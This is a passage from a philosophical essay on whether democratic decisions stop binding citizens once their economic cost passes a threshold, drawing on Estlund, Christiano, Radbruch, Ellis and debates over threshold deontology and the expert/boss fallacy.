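The authority of individual laws has limits too. Estlund says he offers no theory of where they lie, and he thinks only a full moral theory could explain every exception. A law that disenfranchised a minority would not bind, because it would undermine democracy. Nor would a law that punished a crime by boiling the criminal in oil, even though a majority could pass it without damaging democracy. An unjustly high tax does bind, but Estlund assumes that the taxpayer can still live a decent life, an assumption that resembles Christiano's economic minimum.

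One brief remark in the book is closer to a loss threshold. Estlund normally wants people to justify political decisions with reasons that every reasonable point of view could accept. This might sometimes mean doing less good than they otherwise could. Estlund assumes that people should often keep to such reasons anyway if the difference is marginal, but perhaps not if the human race is at stake. He leaves open how large the difference must be to warrant an exception. Much like *L*, the difference is a shortfall from an achievable outcome, but the remark is about how people should justify political decisions, so using it to limit the duty to obey would be another reconstruction.

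Jay (2009), in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy*, objects to the acceptability requirement. After a road accident, a bystander who knows first aid can usually tell the others what to do, simply because of that knowledge, so expertise sometimes seems to bring authority. If Jay is right to reject the requirement, the fact that experts would govern better counts directly against democracy, and it is no longer enough for democracy to beat chance. But the example is persuasive partly because the bystanders agree about what they want to achieve, and voters often disagree about the aims of economic policy.

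### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Raz's account of authority applies to governments of any kind. Its central claim is the "normal justification thesis", quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare course notes: an authority is normally justified if its subjects would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by acting on their own judgment. Rocchè, in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, treats this as an indirect theory, on which people should use the procedure that works best in the long run even though it sometimes gives the wrong answer. One bad decision therefore does not end the authority, but an authority lacks this justification if people would generally do better by judging for themselves.

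In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz also distinguishes clear mistakes in particular directives from great ones. In his example, someone adds up about thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction. If the total is a whole number, the mistake is clear at a glance, though it may be tiny. If the total is wrong by several thousand, nobody may notice until someone does the whole sum again. Raz takes no position on whether clearly wrong directives bind. But he denies that great mistakes generally cancel an authority's power when they are not clear, because people would have to repeat the authority's reasoning to find them, and the point of having an authority was to avoid that.

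This is a serious problem for a rule that mentions only the size of the loss. A defender could amend the rule so that a decision stops binding only when *L* is at least *T* and the loss is clear. Policy (a) might qualify, since everyone notices when income falls by 20%, though they might dispute whether the vote caused it. Policies (b) and (c) almost certainly would not. Nobody can directly observe that income is 1% lower than it might have been, and growth of 2% instead of 3% in any one year could easily be bad luck.

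### Intolerable injustice

The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, a former minister of justice in the Weimar Republic, stated the most explicit threshold. In a 1946 article, he asked what judges should do about Nazi statutes. He thought that law should serve legal certainty, justice and the public benefit, which can conflict. Under what lawyers now call Radbruch's formula, enacted law takes priority even when it is unjust and fails to benefit the people, unless its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. Radbruch added that a statute is not law if its makers deliberately betrayed equality and did not aim at justice.

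In 1968, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied Radbruch's formula to a 1941 decree that had stripped Jewish emigrants of their German citizenship, and treated the decree as void from the beginning. The best-known cases, after reunification, concerned East German border guards. In December 1984, two guards shot a 20-year-old man trying to climb over the Berlin Wall with a ladder, and he died a few hours later. The guards argued that East German law had allowed them to fire. In November 1992, the Federal Court of Justice upheld their convictions for manslaughter, holding that the law could not justify killing unarmed people who only wanted to leave the country. The judges cited Radbruch but also relied on the international human rights covenant that East Germany had ratified, which gave them a more definite standard than "intolerable". They accepted that the border killings were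 not comparable to the Nazis' mass murders, but still found the injustice extreme enough.

The Constitutional Court upheld this approach in 1996, in a case involving former members of East Germany's National Defence Council. The European Court of Human Rights found no breach of the ban on retroactive punishment in 2001, but it relied on East Germany's own laws and international law rather than on Radbruch's formula.

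The formula is about which statutes are valid law, not about the moral duty to obey valid ones, and these courts were dealing with the laws of dictatorships. Applying it to democratic authority therefore extends it. Even then, it would not support a loss threshold, because Radbruch ranked the public benefit below both justice and legal certainty and said that a statute keeps its priority even when it fails to benefit the people.

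### Where a loss of prosperity could count

Neither Christiano's limits nor Radbruch's apply to policies (a), (b) and (c) as long as nobody falls into poverty. In Estlund's test, decisions like these would count against a voting procedure, but each could still be binding. Rawls's condition on hardship might apply to policy (a), but only if it is read more broadly than his words support. Constitutional limits on majorities tend to be similar. Valentini observes in *Justice and Democracy* that a common way to limit majorities is to protect basic rights in the constitution, such as equality before the law, education and subsistence. These protections do not cover the proper extent of redistributive taxation.

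None of these theorists, then, holds that a democratic decision stops binding once it leaves people poor enough compared with what they could have had. For Christiano at least, this is because the assembly's authority comes from equality rather than prosperity. A clear denial of equality therefore removes that authority in a way that a loss of prosperity cannot. A loss threshold needs some other support, such as the importance of people's welfare.

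Christiano's theory could allow bad outcomes to end the duty to obey. He says that some limits on democratic authority come from principles other than those that support democracy, although his book focuses on limits that come from the same principles. A large economic loss could fall under one of these other principles, and a citizen would then weigh it against the duty to obey. A defender of a true threshold would still have to explain why citizens should not weigh smaller losses too.

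Rawls's constitutional convention provides a more promising argument. Its members agree to bear the risk of one another's ignorance, but it would be strange for them to accept that risk without limit. Since they don't know how future votes will go, they would probably want some protection from ruin, whether or not it was unjust. They would also know that the losing side in any vote may be tempted to predict ruin, so they might set the limit very high. Rawls does not make this argument, and his remarks about tax laws suggest he would have been cautious about it.

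Estlund's list includes economic collapse. He uses it to test the procedure, but someone could instead use it as a limit on individual decisions. Policy (a) would reach that limit if a 20% fall in income counts as a collapse. But a collapse is measured from what people already had, not from the benchmark used to measure a loss. Under policy (c), income rises by 2% every year and never collapses, however far it ends up below what the best policy would have produced.

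## When the threshold is crossed, what lapses and who may act?

Suppose parliament passes a tax, and a citizen who owes 500 spends the money on emergency treatment for a sick child. The child's need is more urgent and overrides the duty to pay, but the duty keeps its force, so the citizen should pay after the emergency and perhaps explain the delay. Now suppose the tax applies only to members of one religion. The discrimination undercuts the duty by removing the grounds for it. Many people would say that those members never had a duty to pay, so they have nothing to explain.

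Whether the reasons for complying are overridden or undercut affects how much it takes to justify disobedience. If those reasons have a weight of 10, only opposing reasons that weigh more than 10 can override them, and they keep their weight even then. Undercutting reduces their weight to zero, so a slight inconvenience is reason enough not to comply. Defenders of a threshold view have to say which of these happens when *L* reaches *T*.

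### External and internal limits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links this distinction to the source of the limit. An external limit comes from a principle independent of the values that support democracy, and it overrides democratic authority. For example, if an assembly votes to attack a peaceful country, its citizens have a duty to respect the vote, because that is how they treat one another as equals, but they also have a duty to oppose an unjust war. If the injustice is serious enough, the second duty outweighs the first.

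An internal limit comes from the same principle that gives democracy its authority, and crossing it removes the duty to obey rather than outweighing it. John Locke, for example, thought that political authority rests on consent and that nobody can consent to arbitrary rule, so on his view no vote can create a duty to submit to it.

But Brettschneider (2011), in *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, argues against Christiano that the duty to obey a law keeps some force even when the law violates the values that justify democracy.

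### Does undercutting make democracy a mere instrument?

Christiano and Brettschneider both think that democracy and liberal rights rest on the same values, and both would sometimes let a court strike down a law that violates those rights. They disagree about whether such a law keeps any authority. Christiano thinks a law that clearly violates public equality has none, while Brettschneider thinks it keeps some simply because a democratic procedure produced it, and that courts must balance this authority against the harm the law does.

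Brettschneider compares the law to a promise to meet a friend for coffee. A person who sees an accident on the way must stop to help the victim, but still owes the friend an apology or a later meeting. Civil disobedience may leave a similar obligation. Rawls and Martin Luther King both held that people who rightly break unjust laws should accept their punishment. Brettschneider argues that accepting it shows some fidelity to the particular law, as well as to the legal system.

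Another example is the US Supreme Court's 1989 decision to strike down a Texas law against burning the American flag. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin saw no loss to democracy in such a decision. Brettschneider agrees that the decision was justified, but thinks it would have been better if the Texas legislature had changed the law itself, because elected representatives would then have endorsed free speech.

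This leads to the main objection to Christiano, who holds that democracy has intrinsic value. Brettschneider argues that if a law loses all its authority when it violates public equality, that authority seems to have depended on results all along, and democracy starts to look like only a means of producing them.

Christiano replies that a value can be intrinsic without being unconditional, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Something is intrinsically valuable if its value does not come from what it produces. Its value is conditional if some circumstances cancel it. For example, pleasure is usually good in itself, yet we might think that a sadist's pleasure has no value. Christiano claims only that this account of pleasure is coherent, not that it is right.

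This seems to answer the charge, because a condition for something's value need not be the source of that value. A wedding vow may bind only if neither person is already married, but their being unmarried is not what makes the vow binding.

However, one could just as coherently say that democracy has intrinsic value on condition that income never falls by more than a tenth. Christiano's condition has better support because it comes from the principle that also explains why people should obey the assembly. A law contradicts that principle if it takes away some people's vote, but not if it makes everyone poorer. A defender of a loss threshold that works by undercutting needs to find a similar connection between prosperity and the reason for obeying.

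Christiano also responds to the examples. He argues that people may accept punishment to show good faith or a general fidelity to law, and that the laws King opposed did not have strong democratic credentials. On his view, something is lost when a court has to step in, because it would have been better for the assembly to make a just decision itself. But once the assembly has passed a law that violates public equality, striking it down destroys nothing of value.

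Christiano then argues that small violations are a problem for Brettschneider. Suppose the legislature bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. In an electorate of millions, that person's vote would almost certainly have changed nothing. If every democratic decision has some weight because of how people made it, that weight should sometimes exceed the importance of one person's voting once or twice. Yet he thinks that even a small violation, if clear enough, can justify overturning the decision. Undercutting explains this easily, since the law contradicts the equality on which its authority depends.

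Brettschneider could respond that the law, besides removing one ballot, singles out a citizen as less than an equal, which is a serious wrong however little the ballot was worth. But for this reply to give the right verdict in every such case, the wrong would have to outweigh any democratic decision, and then the weight the decision keeps would make little practical difference. The example is good evidence that clear denials of equal standing undercut the duty to obey. It does not show that every limit works this way, and Christiano accepts that some limits only override the duty.

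### Where a loss of prosperity fits

Policy (a) costs 20% of a year's income but treats nobody as an inferior. On Christiano's account, then, it seems that a purely economic loss can only override the duty to obey. Like the injustice of a war, it can be a strong reason against complying, but the reason to comply remains.

If so, people who disobey still owe something to the citizens whose decision they set aside. The coffee example suggests that they should depart from the decision no more than necessary, explain themselves openly, and comply again once the danger has passed. The loss from policy (a) lasts one year, so the exemption should last no longer than that. Nor would the emergency excuse a minister who used it to rewrite unrelated laws.

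Suppose again that the economic minimum is 12,000 a year and that policy (a) cuts some people's income from 14,000 to 11,200, which is below the minimum. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, treats the minimum as an outcome by which everyone can judge a democracy, and as an internal limit on its authority. An economic loss can therefore undercut the duty to obey if it leaves people without the means to use their rights.

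Even here, the size of the country's loss matters very little. Suppose that policy (a) leaves one million of the country's ten million people with 11,200. Paying each of them 800 would bring them back to the minimum and cost 800 million, or 1% of the total loss of 80 billion. Since the payments only move money between citizens, the total loss would still be 80 billion, but the internal limit would no longer apply. A policy that cost the country only 800 million could also reach the limit if all of it fell on a million people who started with exactly 12,000.

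An economic loss might also undercut authority by disabling the state. Christiano says his argument for democracy would fail at the start if the state were not needed to pursue justice, basic security and public goods. He does not derive a limit on authority from this, but one could argue that a loss severe enough to stop the courts and police from working would remove part of the basis for the duty to obey. Policies (a), (b) and (c) would do far less damage than that, since a country can be much poorer than necessary and still have a working state.

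Viehoff's account gives economic losses a larger role. On this account, a procedure lacks authority if the equality that people gain by obeying it does not justify the expected harm to justice or the common good. Prosperity is plausibly part of the common good. In the example of the unjust war, citizens already have a duty to respect the vote and weigh it against another duty, whereas here the weighing determines whether they have a duty to obey at all. A large economic loss could therefore end authority altogether, although a single bad vote would matter mainly as evidence of what the procedure was likely to do.

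Viehoff adds a limit that depends on voters' motives. Relationships between equals are specially valuable only if people care about one another's good, so a decision may lack authority when citizens vote solely for their own benefit. Suppose retired voters chose policy (c) because they expected to die before most of the shortfall arrived, and gave no thought to younger people. That decision might not bind anyone, even if the loss were small, while an honest mistake with worse results might still bind. But motives are hard to prove, and most voters probably have mixed ones.

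### One law, a field of policy or the whole institution

When a law violates rights, people can usually identify it and disobey only that law. An economic loss often has many causes. Suppose that growth under policy (c) is one percentage point lower because of 20 laws in areas like trade, planning and schooling, each of which lowers growth by 0.05 points. No single law causes a loss close to *T*. If people apply the threshold to each law separately, they must obey all 20, even though they could disobey a single law that did as much damage as all 20 together. If they apply it to the whole group, they may disobey any of the 20, even though repealing any one of them would hardly help.

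A lapse could instead cover economic policy as a whole. Viehoff notes that most theorists of authority already believe in "authority gaps", meaning that some laws a state enforces do not bind the people they apply to. A gap could in principle cover a whole field of policy. But economic policy has no clear boundary. Taxes pay for schools, courts and elections, so people who stopped obeying economic laws would soon weaken institutions whose authority they still accepted.

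It would be far more serious for an assembly to lose its claim to rule altogether. Christiano holds that even when a democracy persistently violates public equality, people should prefer a non-democratic government only if there is good reason to think it would violate public equality much less. A similar test for prosperity would compare the assembly's likely record with that of a feasible replacement, and would also count the inequality of being ruled without a vote. An assembly would rarely fail this test because of a few ruinous budgets.

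The state may be justified in enforcing the law even after the duty to obey has ended. For example, a citizen might have no duty to pay a ruinous tax, while the tax office does no wrong in collecting it. Crossing the threshold would then change less in practice than people might expect.

### The victims or everyone

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a persistent minority undermines democratic authority "at least with respect to the minority". The entry leaves open whether the majority is still bound. Ten extends the effect of a clear injustice to all citizens because the assembly acts in their name and makes law for a world they share.

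For a single unjust law, this seems right. Suppose a law bars one citizen from voting and orders poll workers to turn that citizen away. If the lapse released only the citizen, who could then ignore the law, the poll workers would still have a duty to enforce it. It is hard to believe that public equality requires them to turn the citizen away.

A general weakening of authority is different. Suppose an assembly leaves some people below the economic minimum, and a rich citizen cites this as a reason to stop paying taxes. The rich citizen has lost nothing, and the unpaid taxes might have helped the people below the minimum. It is more plausible that only those people have a weaker duty to obey, at least for laws that don't contribute to their poverty.

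Neither rule fits a loss that merely overrides the duty to obey. In that case, whether a person may disobey depends on how much harm they can prevent by doing so. A customs officer who loses nothing from a ban on medical imports might be more justified in breaking it than a patient who suffers from the ban would be in breaking some other law, if doing so would change nothing.

Everyone loses something under policy (a), including the people who voted for it. If they come to see it as a mistake, they can vote to repeal it. It is harder to say what people may do when they think the loss has passed *T* but cannot persuade the majority.

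### Why being right does not make someone boss

Suppose a decision has lost its authority and a group of economists knows which policy would have been best. It doesn't follow that the economists should now decide. Estlund's reply to such experts is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

Medicine shows that having knowledge is different from having authority. Most of us would be foolish to ignore a good doctor, but Estlund points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to be ruled by anyone, so political experts would need some other basis for their authority.

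Estlund's main example is religion. Suppose one religion is true and its followers know what God wants governments to do. If knowledge were enough for authority, they would have authority over everyone else, including people who sincerely doubted that they had this knowledge. Most people reject this conclusion, even if they think their own religion is the true one. Estlund holds that a justification for ruling must be acceptable to all points of view, including mistaken ones, except those of people who are crazy or vicious, or who simply want to dominate others. The objections of these people have no moral weight, so not every doubter can block a claim to rule.

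Estlund uses an idea he calls normative consent to argue that this requirement does not also defeat democracy, which many people have never agreed to either. Suppose someone who has recently given you a lot of help now needs help cleaning a garage and asks you to work under their direction. If it would be wrong to refuse, Estlund argues, you are under their authority for the job even if you do refuse, because nobody should escape a duty by wrongly withholding consent. He thinks it would likewise be wrong to refuse the authority of a democracy that does better than chance, provided that people with any acceptable point of view can recognise that it does. Refusing to be ruled by economists would not be wrong in the same way, as long as people could reasonably doubt which economists to trust.

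A lapse in democratic authority does not remove these doubts. When people no longer have a duty to obey the assembly, they do not thereby acquire a duty to obey someone else, whether an economist, a general or an AI system. Suppose that voters ban all imports and the loss passes *T*. Perhaps a customs officer may now let goods through, but the officer has not gained the power to set a tariff that importers have a duty to pay.

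There is also a practical obstacle, since, as Viehoff observes, a decision maker cannot settle a dispute unless the parties share a belief about who the decision maker is. If three experts recommend three different tariffs and each has followers, the country still disagrees about the tariff and has lost its accepted way of settling the disagreement.

Giving experts extra votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed, would be less drastic than putting them in charge. In *Debate: On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality* (2009), Estlund argues that Christiano has no obvious way to rule this out. The stated reason for giving educated people extra votes could be that they are better at finding policies that serve everyone's interests equally, which need not express the view that their own interests matter more. Christiano replies that people disagree along partisan lines about what makes someone competent,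 so those with fewer votes would have good reason to suspect that their interests counted for less.

Estlund also rejects extra votes for the educated, but his reason is that people could reasonably object to any list of wiser citizens, even if nobody suspects bias. His explanation covers more cases, since a person can doubt an expert's judgment without doubting the expert's goodwill. Both explanations depend on disagreement about who is competent, so both would be weaker if a decision-maker's record were so good that nobody could reasonably dispute it.

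Unelected rulers have a less impressive record in practice. Christiano cites growing evidence that robust democracies, with high participation and real competition between groups, protect basic rights significantly better than authoritarian states and weaker democracies do. He also doubts that giving power to an even smaller group would reliably stop a majority from abusing a minority. This evidence concerns rights rather than income, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions economists who argue that democracy promotes growth. All this suggests that people who would replace the assembly to avoid a loss should expect losses from the replacement too, though it doesn't show that the voters are right about any particular policy.

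If a vote loses its authority because of its results, the replacement can still be democratic, because the citizens can decide again in a different way. Ten points out that several procedures might each treat people publicly as equals, and that the choice between them should then depend on their results. For example, a country could give an upper house limited powers to bring more points of view into the debate, or require a second vote on decisions with very large expected harm. Viehoff also counts taking turns and arbitration by an impartial third party as ways of sharing power equally.

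### Who judges?

Voters who disagree about an import ban will probably disagree about its cost too. Suppose 55% vote for the ban. The other 45% say it will reduce income by a quarter and that this loss exceeds *T*. The majority says the loss will be 3%. The duty to obey depends on who is right, so the two sides need a way to settle the dispute.

Citizens who disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed could hold another vote, but the same majority would probably win it. A threshold that applies only when the majority agrees it has been crossed would give the minority little protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related regress in arguments that base democracy on disagreement. If people also disagree about the democratic method, they seem to need a higher procedure to settle that, and then another to settle disagreements about that procedure.

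If each person judges instead, the threshold might undo the settlement that democracy was supposed to provide. Locke, whom Viehoff quotes, wrote that political society excludes private judgment so that "the community comes to be umpire". People have not really accepted an umpire if they can always decide for themselves that *L* has passed *T*.

One possible reply is that a duty can lapse even if nobody has the authority to announce it. Whether the loss has passed *T* is a fact, and people who disobey can appeal to that fact rather than to their own opinion. Viehoff makes the same point about people who disobey unjust laws. The reply shows that a threshold view is coherent without a judge, but it gives little help to someone who has to act before the facts are clear.

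False alarms could also be much more common than correct ones, even among careful people. Suppose that one democratic decision in 100 causes a loss above *T*, and that a well-informed citizen classifies decisions correctly 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 decisions, 100 are above the threshold, and the citizen recognises 95 of them. The other 9,900 are below it, but the citizen wrongly places 495 of them above it. So only 95 of the citizen's 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. The figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever disastrous decisions are much rarer than ordinary ones.

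Estlund's comparison with juries suggests that an official may be right that a policy is ruinous and still be wrong to block it. A vigilante who punishes an acquitted person acts wrongly even if that person was guilty, because a proper trial has settled the matter. But Estlund says that verdicts bind only within limits, so the comparison cannot show that the official must accept any loss, however large.

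Christiano avoids part of the problem by requiring violations of public equality to be clear to everyone. People don't need an arbiter to tell them whether a law has taken away a citizen's vote. Adding a clarity condition to the loss threshold, as Raz's distinction between clear and great mistakes suggested, would prevent many wrong judgments too. But if a loss were that obvious, the voters would probably reverse the policy themselves. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, who had a low opinion of voters, still expected them to remove politicians whose failures nearly anyone could see, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A clear threshold would then matter mainly when a loss would become irreversible before the next election.

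Another reason for Viehoff's proposal that citizens judge a general rule of disobedience, rather than each decision, is that equality suffers even when people only threaten to disobey if a vote goes the wrong way. Suppose the head of a central bank says that the bank will block any budget it considers ruinous. Legislators may then avoid certain budgets even if the bank never blocks one, which gives the bank's head more influence than other citizens. A rule that lets officials act on their own estimates of *L* therefore harms equality in every year when they could use it, even if they don't.

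A court could judge instead. Christiano would accept judicial review if courts reliably struck down laws that violate public equality and left other laws alone, but he is not sure that American courts meet this standard. Hickey (2022), in *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review*, bases the case for courts on their contribution to the legitimacy of the state's authority, and denies the common charge that defenders of judicial review must believe judges know best about justice. If Hickey is right, a court can enforce the limits of democratic authority without committing the expert/boss fallacy.

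Courts are less suited to judging economic losses. Brettschneider considers the right to an economic minimum. Citizens often reasonably disagree about which policies would provide the minimum, or whether people already have it. When they do, he would have courts defer to the legislature, even if it has in fact violated the right. He thinks Christiano's view would let courts intervene whenever an economic policy failed to provide the minimum, though Christiano could answer that the failure must be publicly clear. If courts should defer even about the economic minimum, the case for deferring is stronger when the complaint is only that the country could have been richer.

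Citizens could also agree on a judge before any dispute arises. A legislature could appoint an independent body to estimate the losses from major decisions, and require a new vote whenever an estimate exceeded a stated figure for *T*. The body would measure *L* but could not choose policy, so it would not become anyone's boss. People who later disliked an estimate would have accepted the method before they knew whom it would help. The majority could still vote for the same policy again, and the arrangement would not settle whether the minority should obey it then. It would also work only if the legislature could agree on the figure for *T*.

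## Is any threshold arbitrary?

Suppose that a legislature tries to agree on a figure for *T*, and a member proposes 20% of a year's income. Someone asks why it shouldn't be 19% or 21%. Critics often say that any such figure is arbitrary, but they may have one of four complaints in mind:

- No reason favours 20% over the numbers on either side of it.
- Nothing in the theory explains why the duty to obey should have a threshold at all.
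- A tiny change in the loss, from 19.9% to 20%, turns a binding decision into one that people may ignore.
- Near the threshold, people have perverse incentives, such as making a bad policy slightly worse so that they may resist it.

Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others. For example, a vague threshold may make the change in the verdict less sudden, but it doesn't give anyone more reason to choose 20%.

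### Why this number?

Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines terrorists who threaten to kill their hostages unless somebody else commits a murder. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one hostage, Act 2 is murdering one person to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is permissible. This seems to involve four claims:

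1. At some number *n*, the act stops being wrong.
2. Any choice of *n* is arbitrary.
3. *n* marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

The claims are inconsistent, and Ellis argues that threshold deontologists have no good way to give one up. They could defend a particular *n*, such as ten, by pointing out that ten deaths are much worse than two, but that doesn't show that ten are enough. They could say that a wise person would use judgement. Ellis answers that judgement needs a basis, and nobody has explained how the number of lives bears on the wrongness of murder. Or they could say that the right number exists but nobody knows it. Ellis compares this with the belief that God makes a foetus a person at a precise moment, which Ellis considers false but sensible, because there may be things about persons that we don't understand.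 But it is hard to imagine what further fact about 27 deaths could explain a threshold at Act 27.

Ellis traces the difficulty to the structure of deontology. Murder is wrong in itself, while saving lives matters because of its results, and there seems to be no common scale for weighing them. Speeding on a deserted road to get a heart attack patient to hospital is different. People may disagree about how ill the patient must be, but speed limits exist to prevent death and injury, so the reason for the rule and the reason for breaking it are of the same kind.

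Democratic authority could resemble either case. If people should obey the assembly only because obedience gives better results over the years, the threshold isn't arbitrary, because they can in principle calculate it. Suppose, using invented figures, that widespread disobedience costs the country 10% of a year's income. When citizens believe a policy will cause a large loss *L*, they are right half the time, and the policy is harmless the other half. Disobeying then saves *L*/2 on average, so it is worth the cost only if *L* is above 20% of a year's income.

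The intrinsic value of democracy raises the threshold. If denying fellow citizens an equal say is as bad as losing a further *v*% of income, the threshold becomes 2 × (10 + *v*)%, which is 30% if *v* is 5 and 50% if *v* is 15. It is hard to see how we could work out the right value from Christiano's principle of public equality or Viehoff's objection to unequal power. Ellis's objection therefore applies to the part of the threshold that comes from democracy's intrinsic value, and without that part the view is a form of instrumentalism.

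### Why any threshold?

Alexander also worries that deontologists add thresholds only to escape counterexamples, when nothing else in their theory calls for them. Moore answers this charge well in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* with the principle that the most stringent obligation always prevails, which makes an extra rule for catastrophes unnecessary. But the principle doesn't provide a number for the threshold, and Moore accepts that defenders must explain "stringency" without assuming what they want to prove.

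Moore's chapter appeared in Heidi Hurd's collection *Moral Puzzles and Legal Perplexities*, along with Arneson's "Deontology's Travails", Kevin Cole's chapter giving threshold deontology "two cheers", and a response by Alexander. The exchange did not settle where thresholds belong. When Alexander and Moore revised their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry in 2024, they put the location of the threshold first among the view's theoretical difficulties, although Alexander attacks the view and Moore defends it.

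A precise threshold can sometimes follow from a general principle. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney considers someone who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to spend the afternoon helping a friend paint a house. Suppose that keeping a promise is better than any outcome where no duty is at stake, and that breaking one is worse. The outcomes, from best to worst, are then keeping a real promise, enjoying the game without having promised, painting without having promised, and breaking a promise.

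If the chance that the person promised is 60%, painting has a 60% chance of turning out at least as well as an innocent afternoon at the game. Going to the game has only a 40% chance of turning out that well, and it could lead to the worst outcome. Choosing the game would be irrational, because painting is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some of them. This argument fails when the chance of a promise is below one half. At 40%, for example, the game is more likely than painting to reach the second-best level.

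Tarsney's argument concerns how likely an act is to breach a duty, and it assumes that the duty outranks everything else. It can't establish how large a loss would defeat a duty to obey. But it shows that a threshold can rest on a principle that doesn't mention thresholds. For democratic authority, that principle might be the wish for protection from ruin that the members of Rawls's constitutional convention would probably have, though they couldn't decide from this wish alone whether the limit should be 20% or 30%.

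Shelly Kagan is more suspicious of thresholds in general. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, a 2025 article on which beings matter morally and how much, quotes Kagan's 2019 remark that "the very idea of this sort of sharp cutoff point seems arbitrary". Kagan is discussing how much autonomy a being needs to have rights, and proposes that any autonomy at all gives it some moral protection, with stronger rights at higher levels. Applied to political authority, this would mean that every loss weakens the reasons for obeying, as in ordinary weighing of reasons. But a citizen must still decide whether to pay a tax, so at some level of loss the reasons for obeying will no longer be strong enough. Kagan's worry therefore counts against the claim that smaller losses have no weight, but not against the idea that a duty can end at a certain point.

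### Sudden changes and vague zones

A sudden change in the verdict matters much more for a strict threshold than for ordinary weighing. Suppose again that the reasons for complying have a weight of 10. Under ordinary weighing, a loss of 9.9 leaves compliance ahead by only 0.1, so it matters little which way the citizen decides. Under a strict threshold of 10, the same loss doesn't count, and compliance is ahead by the full 10. If the loss grows by another 0.1, that entire lead disappears at once.

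Many philosophers would reply that the threshold is vague. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but a single grain is not a heap. The duty to obey might likewise fade without ending at any exact point. Ellis accepts that wrongness could fade in this way, as red turns into orange. For example, murdering one person to save 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel falls between Act 56 (murdering one to save 56) and Act 57 (murdering one to save 57), and one could keep adding cases between them.

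Ellis denies that vagueness answers the complaint that a threshold's location is arbitrary. Showing that acts gradually become right somewhere between Acts 50 and 60 takes as much argument as showing that they become right at Act 56. Wide agreement in people's judgements settles roughly where red ends, but Ellis thinks it cannot settle moral boundaries, because a person must always be able to ask whether the whole group is mistaken.

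*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It distinguishes between arbitrariness and vagueness, two ideas that people often confuse. A threshold is arbitrary if nothing sufficiently justifies its position, and vague if some cases have no definite answer even for someone who knows all the facts. A vague zone still has edges, so a critic can ask why it begins at 15% rather than 14%. The article adds that vagueness is more acceptable when less is at stake. Parents can tell a child to play outside until it gets dark without giving an exact time, but they would want a clearer rule for deciding which beings have rights.

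The article proposes accepting that the threshold is arbitrary and making less depend on it. On this "moderate discontinuity" view, crossing the line changes a being's status only moderately, and any large difference between two beings comes mainly from their distance from the line. Democratic authority could work similarly if the threshold rises with the seriousness of the disobedience. Suppose that a loss of 15% excuses people from minor regulations, a loss of 25% from a tax, and only a loss of 50% allows an official to block the policy. An increase from 14.9% to 15% then makes little practical difference. But the legislature would have to justify three numbers instead of one, so a sliding scale makes the jumps smaller without making their locations less arbitrary.

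Cook replaces the single tipping point with a range. For example, murdering one person might be wrong up to Act 49, optional from Act 50 to Act 100, and required after that. In the optional range, the wrongness of killing and the wrongness of letting people die are roughly equal, which Cook thinks explains why our intuitions become uncertain there. The range avoids a jump from forbidden to required, but both boundaries need a justification.

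### Surveys and conventional lines

Cook would find those boundaries by asking people. The range begins where a group's considered judgements become uncertain, on average, and ends where most of the uncertainty has gone. Cook agrees with Ellis that no common scale exists for duties and consequences, but points out that ordinary people weigh both anyway. Cook argues that their judgements are the proper evidence for where threshold deontology's thresholds are, since the theory is supposed to describe common-sense morality.

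Alexander wrote that even if almost everyone set the threshold at 56 lives, we would still need a deeper explanation of why that intuition should decide the matter. Ellis thinks such agreement would be a complete mystery. Cook replies that a theory designed to organise people's intuitions doesn't need to explain them further, and that groups can revise their thresholds as they learn and reflect. Cook also accepts that thresholds may differ between cultures and doubts that any culture has the one correct set.

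This answers the complaint about location only for someone who thinks moral thresholds depend on a group's values. If the average start of the optional range moved from 50 to 60 between two surveys, Cook would apparently have to say that Act 55 had changed from permissible to wrong. That seems odd for murder, but it may be less odd for the duty to obey a particular assembly, since members of that political community owe the duty to one another.

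Cook sets aside the intuitions of absolutists and of people who think only consequences matter, because both groups reject common sense. A survey about democratic authority would presumably set aside people who think votes always bind and people who care only about results. But these people are citizens too, and if they must obey because everyone has an equal say, it is awkward to ignore their answers about when they must obey.

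A single extreme answer can also distort an average. Suppose nine people choose 20% and a tenth, who wants no limit, answers 100%. The mean is 28%, so one person has moved the threshold by eight points. The median, or middle answer, stays at 20%, so it would be a better choice, though it provides no deeper reason for the number.

Another approach is to draw a line by convention, as countries do with the voting age. Hardly anyone thinks children should vote at 3 or adults should wait until 30. Perhaps we can narrow the range to ages 16 to 21, but no argument shows that 18 is exactly right. Legislators choose 18 anyway, because officials need a definite rule.

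Ellis recommends something like this for morality itself, calling it "the Legal Model". A law's aim indicates roughly where a cutoff belongs, and legislators can choose an arbitrary point within that range because no other point is better. Ellis suggests thinking of moral requirements as continuous with law and as sharing its aims.

Few people would accept a threshold set by convention for murder, because they think murder is wrong whatever the law aims at. Such a threshold is more plausible for democratic authority. People need common rules partly because several different rules would do, and a common threshold could be useful for the same reason. If good arguments support a figure between 15% and 25%, agreeing on 20% may be better than letting everyone apply a slightly different figure. As long as there is a good argument for the range, a convention largely answers the complaint that the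 threshold's location is arbitrary. It doesn't remove the sudden change at the threshold, and a precise, public line is probably easier to exploit.

### Alexander's cases near the threshold

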